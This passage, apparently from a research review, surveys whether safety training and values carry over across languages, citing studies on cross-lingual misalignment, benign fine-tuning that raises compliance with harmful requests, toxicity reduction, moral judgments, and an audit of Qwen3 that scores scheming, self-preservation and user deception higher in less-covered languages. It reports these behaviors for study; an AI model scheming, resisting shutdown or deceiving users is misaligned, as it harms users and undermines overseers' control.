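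The misalignment reached every language, though unevenly. The researchers also found what appears to be a single misalignment direction that the languages share, and transfer was strongest in the languages whose representations overlapped most with it. Cohere's *Tiny Aya in the wild* (2026) also reports that the strength of transfer varied significantly between pairs of languages. As of July 2026, the team had not released the full work, and its abstract gives no rate for each language, so the size of the differences is unclear.

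We would expect this result if values attach to something language-neutral. But with only seven other languages, many factors could correlate with overlap by chance, including how much text the model was trained on in each language. An experiment like Nadaf's would be stronger evidence. If removing the shared direction during English training also protected Hindi and Yoruba, the direction would have to be part of the cause.

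Cohere Labs' *Inside Tiny Aya*, by a separate team, used sparse autoencoders to study the same family of models. It reports that about 76% of 16,384 features in one late layer were active across many languages and scripts, while 6% belonged to a single script and 1.4% to a single language. The exact shares depend on how strictly one counts a feature as active. Misalignment can spread unevenly even when most features are shared, because a feature that counts as universal can still be much weaker in some languages than in others. A count of all features also does not show which of them matter for harm. The autoencoders' training text contained no Hausa, so they are a poor guide to one of the languages in the misalignment study.

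Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break*, another project on Tiny Aya, found a problem with measuring safety this way. It tested the model on harmful requests that mixed English with Hindi or Romanian. Before any further training, the model gave confused replies to about 30% of them, such as answering in the wrong language or treating the request as something to translate. A test that sorts replies into safe and unsafe would have counted 96% of replies as safe, although the model refused only 66% of the requests.

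Confusion could distort comparisons between languages too. A model that writes poor Yoruba may give a muddled answer where it would have given a harmful one in English, and a simple test would count this as failed transfer. Models are probably most confused in the languages whose representations overlap least with English. Unless researchers score confused answers separately, they could mistake weak language skills for poor transfer of values.

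### Harmless training in nine languages

Developers often fine-tune a model to improve it in a particular language, using examples that have nothing to do with safety. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested whether this affects how likely a model is to help with harmful requests. They wrote 1,000 harmless prompts and answers with an AI model's help and translated them from English into Chinese, Danish, Greek, Hindi, Irish, Portuguese, Spanish and Tagalog. They then trained a separate copy of each of six small models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) on each language.

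Each copy received 440 harmful requests in English and the same requests in the language it was trained in. Native speakers had checked the translations. The table shows the percentage of requests that the smallest model in each family complied with, before and after training.

| Model | Language of training | English requests | Requests in the language of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 (1B) | English | 30.2 → 65.5 | – |
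| Gemma-3 (1B) | Portuguese | 30.2 → 72.0 | 17.7 → 60.3 |
| Gemma-3 (1B) | Hindi | 30.2 → 76.8 | 16.6 → 42.0 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | English | 34.5 → 38.4 | – |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | Portuguese | 34.5 → 49.5 | 13.2 → 25.8 |
| Llama-3.2 (1B) | Hindi | 34.5 → 50.5 | 23.0 → 13.7 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | English | 83.2 → 69.8 | – |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | Portuguese | 83.2 → 72.5 | 65.7 → 43.0 |
| Qwen3 (0.6B) | Hindi | 83.2 → 36.5 | 42.3 → 4.8 |

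Training in Hindi made Gemma much more compliant in both Hindi and English, which looks like the loss of something the languages share. After training on the same Hindi examples, Llama complied with 16 percentage points more of the English requests but 9 points fewer of the Hindi ones. If one language-neutral disposition controlled refusals in both languages, compliance should have moved in the same direction in both. Qwen's drop in compliance may have little to do with values, because the model also answered fewer harmless requests and may simply have deteriorated.

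The larger models generally changed less, but the result for one of them, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, depended on the language. It hardly changed when Hawkins and colleagues trained and tested it in English, but after training in Portuguese it complied with four times as many Portuguese requests as before. A developer who ran only the English experiment would have concluded that training on harmless data was safe.

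In two of the small models, compliance rose more in languages with more text online when Hawkins and colleagues tested each copy in the language of its training. The correlations were 0.84 for Llama and 0.70 for Gemma, while the other four models showed no reliable relationship. Perhaps a small model learns to follow instructions, including ones it should refuse, more readily in a language it already knows well. The Irish results are hard to interpret because 17% of the Irish translations that native speakers sampled were inaccurate, compared with 1–2% in the other languages.

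The researchers also measured how training changed the models' internal activations. For each layer, they subtracted the average activation for harmless requests from the average for harmful ones, which gives a direction that separates the two. They then measured how far training had moved this direction. English training moved it furthest in five of the six models, yet often changed their behavior least. In the Llama models, the smallest movements came with the largest rises in compliance, while in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen models, small movements came with more refusals. The amount of internal change is therefore a poor guide to its effect on behavior.

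The study covered only English and the language of training, so it cannot show whether Portuguese training affects Spanish more than Chinese, as we would expect if transfer is stronger between similar languages. Its examples also had no moral content, so the experiment shows how easily refusals can be disturbed in different languages but not how a newly taught value spreads.

### Training against toxic text

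The most encouraging evidence that good values carry over to other languages comes from *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages* (Li, Yong and Bach, 2024). Li, Yong and Bach trained several models on 24,576 English prompts, each with one toxic continuation and one harmless one. They used direct preference optimization, which makes a model more likely to write the preferred text in each pair, here the harmless one, and less likely to write the other.

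The models then continued each prompt 25 times, with prompts in 17 languages. mGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, produced at least one toxic continuation for 46.8% of the prompts before training and 3.9% afterwards, although it had trained only on English examples. The figure for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 fell from 64.2% to 20.1%. Llama 3 may have improved less because the larger models received a lighter form of training, which adjusted less than 2% of their parameters.

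Li, Yong and Bach also found part of the mechanism. They identified 36 of mGPT's 196,608 MLP neurons that were active before toxic text and made toxic words more likely, often in several languages. Directly reducing these neurons' activity lowered the average toxicity score over the 17 languages from 0.175 to 0.032. The English training had also reduced their activity in every language. This is causal evidence that components shared across languages contribute to toxic output, and that training in one language can change those components' activity in all of them.

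Toxicity tended to fall most in the languages that the model represents most like English. The researchers measured this likeness by how often the model's representation of a sentence could pick out its English translation from 200 candidates. This measure had a correlation of 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech improved least, and they also had the least text in mGPT's training data. Likeness to English could explain the reduction in toxicity, or the reverse, or a third factor such as the model's general skill in a language could explain both.

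Later studies have found less consistent transfer. Beniwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking mBad!*, fine-tuned models on 300 harmless sentences in one language and measured toxicity in others. The 8-billion-parameter model Aya Expanse had an average toxicity score of 23 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on Spanish sentences lowered it by 10.4 points and on German ones by 9.3, but fine-tuning on Chinese sentences raised it by 8.2 and on Hindi ones by 9.6.

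Beniwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to similar scripts and to each language's share of the original training text. They also observe that Indo-European languages transfer better, but Hindi, which is Indo-European, gave the worst results. Hindi training failed in Hindi itself, raising toxicity by 12.7 points, so its poor results in other languages cannot count as a failure of transfer. The method may partly explain this failure, because 300 harmless sentences give a model far less information about what to avoid than thousands of contrasting pairs.

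Another approach, knowledge editing, changes selected parameters to correct a particular behavior. *On the Robustness of Knowledge Editing for Detoxification* (2026) reports that edits made in English mostly failed to protect models in other languages. The main exception was one combination of model and method. All of these models may have a shared component, but a correction reaches other languages only if the training happens to change it. An edit could also block one English route to the behavior and leave other routes open.

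Good transfer for toxicity does not imply good transfer for honesty, because toxicity is a relatively easy case. A model can avoid slurs by making certain words less likely, without representing who is insulting whom. To be honest, it has to represent who believes what and who caused the belief.

### Moral questions in six languages

Surveys of moral judgment measure something closer to values, but they usually test finished models without further training. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tests open models on moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The updated study covers 13 models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 models from 2026. The models had to reason step by step and judge whether an action was permissible, and the researchers compared their answers with human judgments.

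One question set, UniMoral, includes human judgments in each of the six languages. The scores below measure agreement with the majority judgment, where 1 is perfect agreement.

| Language | Agreement with its own speakers |
|---|---|
| English | 0.75 |
| Spanish | 0.63 |
| Chinese | 0.62 |
| Russian | 0.57 |
| Arabic | 0.47 |
| Hindi | 0.32 |

Translation errors probably don't explain this gap, since the questions and the judgments already existed in all six languages. The other question sets needed machine translation, and Farid and colleagues checked that it mostly preserved the meaning.

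Cultural knowledge does not explain the scores well either. If the models had learned each community's views and answered accordingly, their verdicts would differ between Hindi and English but agree with speakers of both languages. Instead, the models agreed with Hindi speakers least. On questions that originated in China, scored against Chinese people's judgments, they did slightly better in Russian (0.51) than in Chinese. The models seem to be less reliable outside English rather than well adapted to each community.

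Some of the gap could still come from disagreement among speakers. If Hindi speakers disagreed with each other more often than English speakers did, no model could predict the majority's view as well in Hindi as in English. Comparing each model's score with how well one native speaker predicts the majority would correct for this.

The written reasoning varied less across languages than the verdicts did. Farid and colleagues had another AI model label the ethical theories in explanations by Qwen3.5-27B, the most accurate of the 13 models. In five languages, the explanations relied most on utilitarianism, which judges actions by their effects on people's welfare, but in Hindi they relied most on duties. Farid and colleagues conclude that languages share moral abstractions but that models reach different judgments with them. This would fit a model that has one moral vocabulary but applies it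 less reliably in some languages. However, a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its answer, as with Claude's account of how it adds numbers.

These surveys also tend to confuse the effect of the question's language with that of the reasoning's language. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (2026) points out that most of them change only the language of the question, or change both together. A Hindi question normally leads to Hindi reasoning, so an unusual verdict could arise because the model misread the question or because it reasoned differently in Hindi. Testing all four combinations of question and reasoning language, using English and Hindi, would separate the two effects. If the verdict depended on the language of the question even when all the reasoning was in English, the model would be having trouble understanding the question. If it depended on the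 language of the reasoning, starting from shared concepts would not have been enough to keep the model's judgment the same across languages.

### An audit of Qwen3

A model can give good answers about ethics and still behave badly in a long conversation. In *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026) audited Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba has released for general use. They used Petri, a tool in which one AI model acts out a scenario with the model under test and another scores the conversation for bad behavior from 1 to 10.

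The researchers combined five behaviors into an index of scheming, which means covertly pursuing a bad goal while appearing cooperative. The average score was 2.06 in Chinese and 2.08 in English, the two languages they believe dominate Qwen's training text. It was between 2.63 and 2.65 in Spanish, Arabic and Portuguese, and 3.16 in Vietnamese. On average, these four less-covered languages scored 34.2% higher than Chinese and English.

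Self-preservation accounts for just over half of this difference. It scored 3.4 in Spanish, 2.6 in Portuguese and 4.4 in Vietnamese, but only 1.0, the minimum, in Chinese, English and Arabic. Without it, the gap between the two groups of languages falls to about 18%. Arabic's score also shows that less training text does not always go with more self-preservation. Deception of the user, the behavior closest to the value of honesty, varied much less, from 2.0 in Chinese to 2.7 in Arabic. English and Spanish had the same deception score.

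The comparison has other weaknesses. Alibaba does not publish the proportions of languages in Qwen's training text, so Truong and colleagues had to estimate them. A single AI model scored all the conversations and might score some languages more harshly. The index also includes emotional manipulation and encouraging a user's delusions, which need not involve a hidden goal. The audit gives some reason to think that Qwen behaves worse outside its two main languages, but it does not show that the model's values fail to carry over, because the difference could have existed before any safety training.

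### Does transfer follow shared features?

In ordinary language tasks, training in one language tends to carry over better to another when the model represents the two languages similarly. *First Align, then Predict* (2021) reports correlations between similarity and transfer of 0.76 for analysing sentence structure, 0.75 for identifying parts of speech and 0.47 for recognising names. The toxicity results and the Tiny Aya study suggest that something similar holds for good and bad behavior.

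Work on refusing dangerous requests also provides causal evidence. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) describes neurons that support safe behavior in English and other languages, and reports that strengthening them makes models more consistent across languages. *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) extends this work from single neurons to pathways through many layers, and a small set of shared pathways appears to carry safe behavior from well-resourced languages to the rest. The research on neurons deals with weapons, self-harm and extreme violence, on which cultures largely agree, so its findings may not apply to more disputed values.

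Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, concludes that the representation behind refusals appears to be shared among well-resourced languages but less reliable in the least-resourced ones. These are the languages where sharing is needed most. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports a similar weakness in African languages. Harmful requests in these languages were only weakly connected to the model's English representation of harm, whether they were translated literally or used local wording. That evidence is correlational.

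High feature overlap in some layers is not enough to show that trained values carry over to other languages. According to *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), languages share safety-related features most in the middle layers of Llama and Gemma, but the signals that distinguish harmful from harmless requests are strongest in late layers. In Gemma's middle layers, the overlap between German and Chinese reached 0.43 for features linked to harmless requests. In the late layers, the overlap between English and any other language was at most 0.04 for Gemma and 0.03 for Llama. A model could therefore share a concept of harm between two languages but use largely separate features to decide how to respond.

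Trained values seem to transfer better between languages that share more of the particular components that training changes. The total number of shared features predicts transfer much less well. Even the link to those particular components is uncertain, because when a language has more training text, it usually also shares more with English, the model is better at it, and developers have probably given the model more safety examples in it.

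Pairs of closely related languages could help to separate these explanations. Everyday Hindi and Urdu, for example, are very similar when spoken but are written in different scripts. Researchers could measure each language's overlap with the direction for misalignment before any harmful training, predict how much misalignment will transfer to it, and then do the harmful training in English. Repeating this for many languages, with the amount of training text held constant, would show whether overlap predicts transfer by itself. Researchers could control the amount of text by training small models from scratch, like those of Harrasse and colleagues.

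An intervention could then test whether the features that English and Hindi share cause the transfer. Researchers would teach a model honesty in English while blocking changes to those features. If the model became honest in English but not in Hindi, and unblocked training improved honesty in both languages, the shared features would be responsible. The Hindi test should include pairs of cases that differ only in who deceives whom, such as a company misleading a customer and a customer misleading a company. A model that had only learned to avoid words associated with lying would treat both cases alike, even when its task was to protect the victim.
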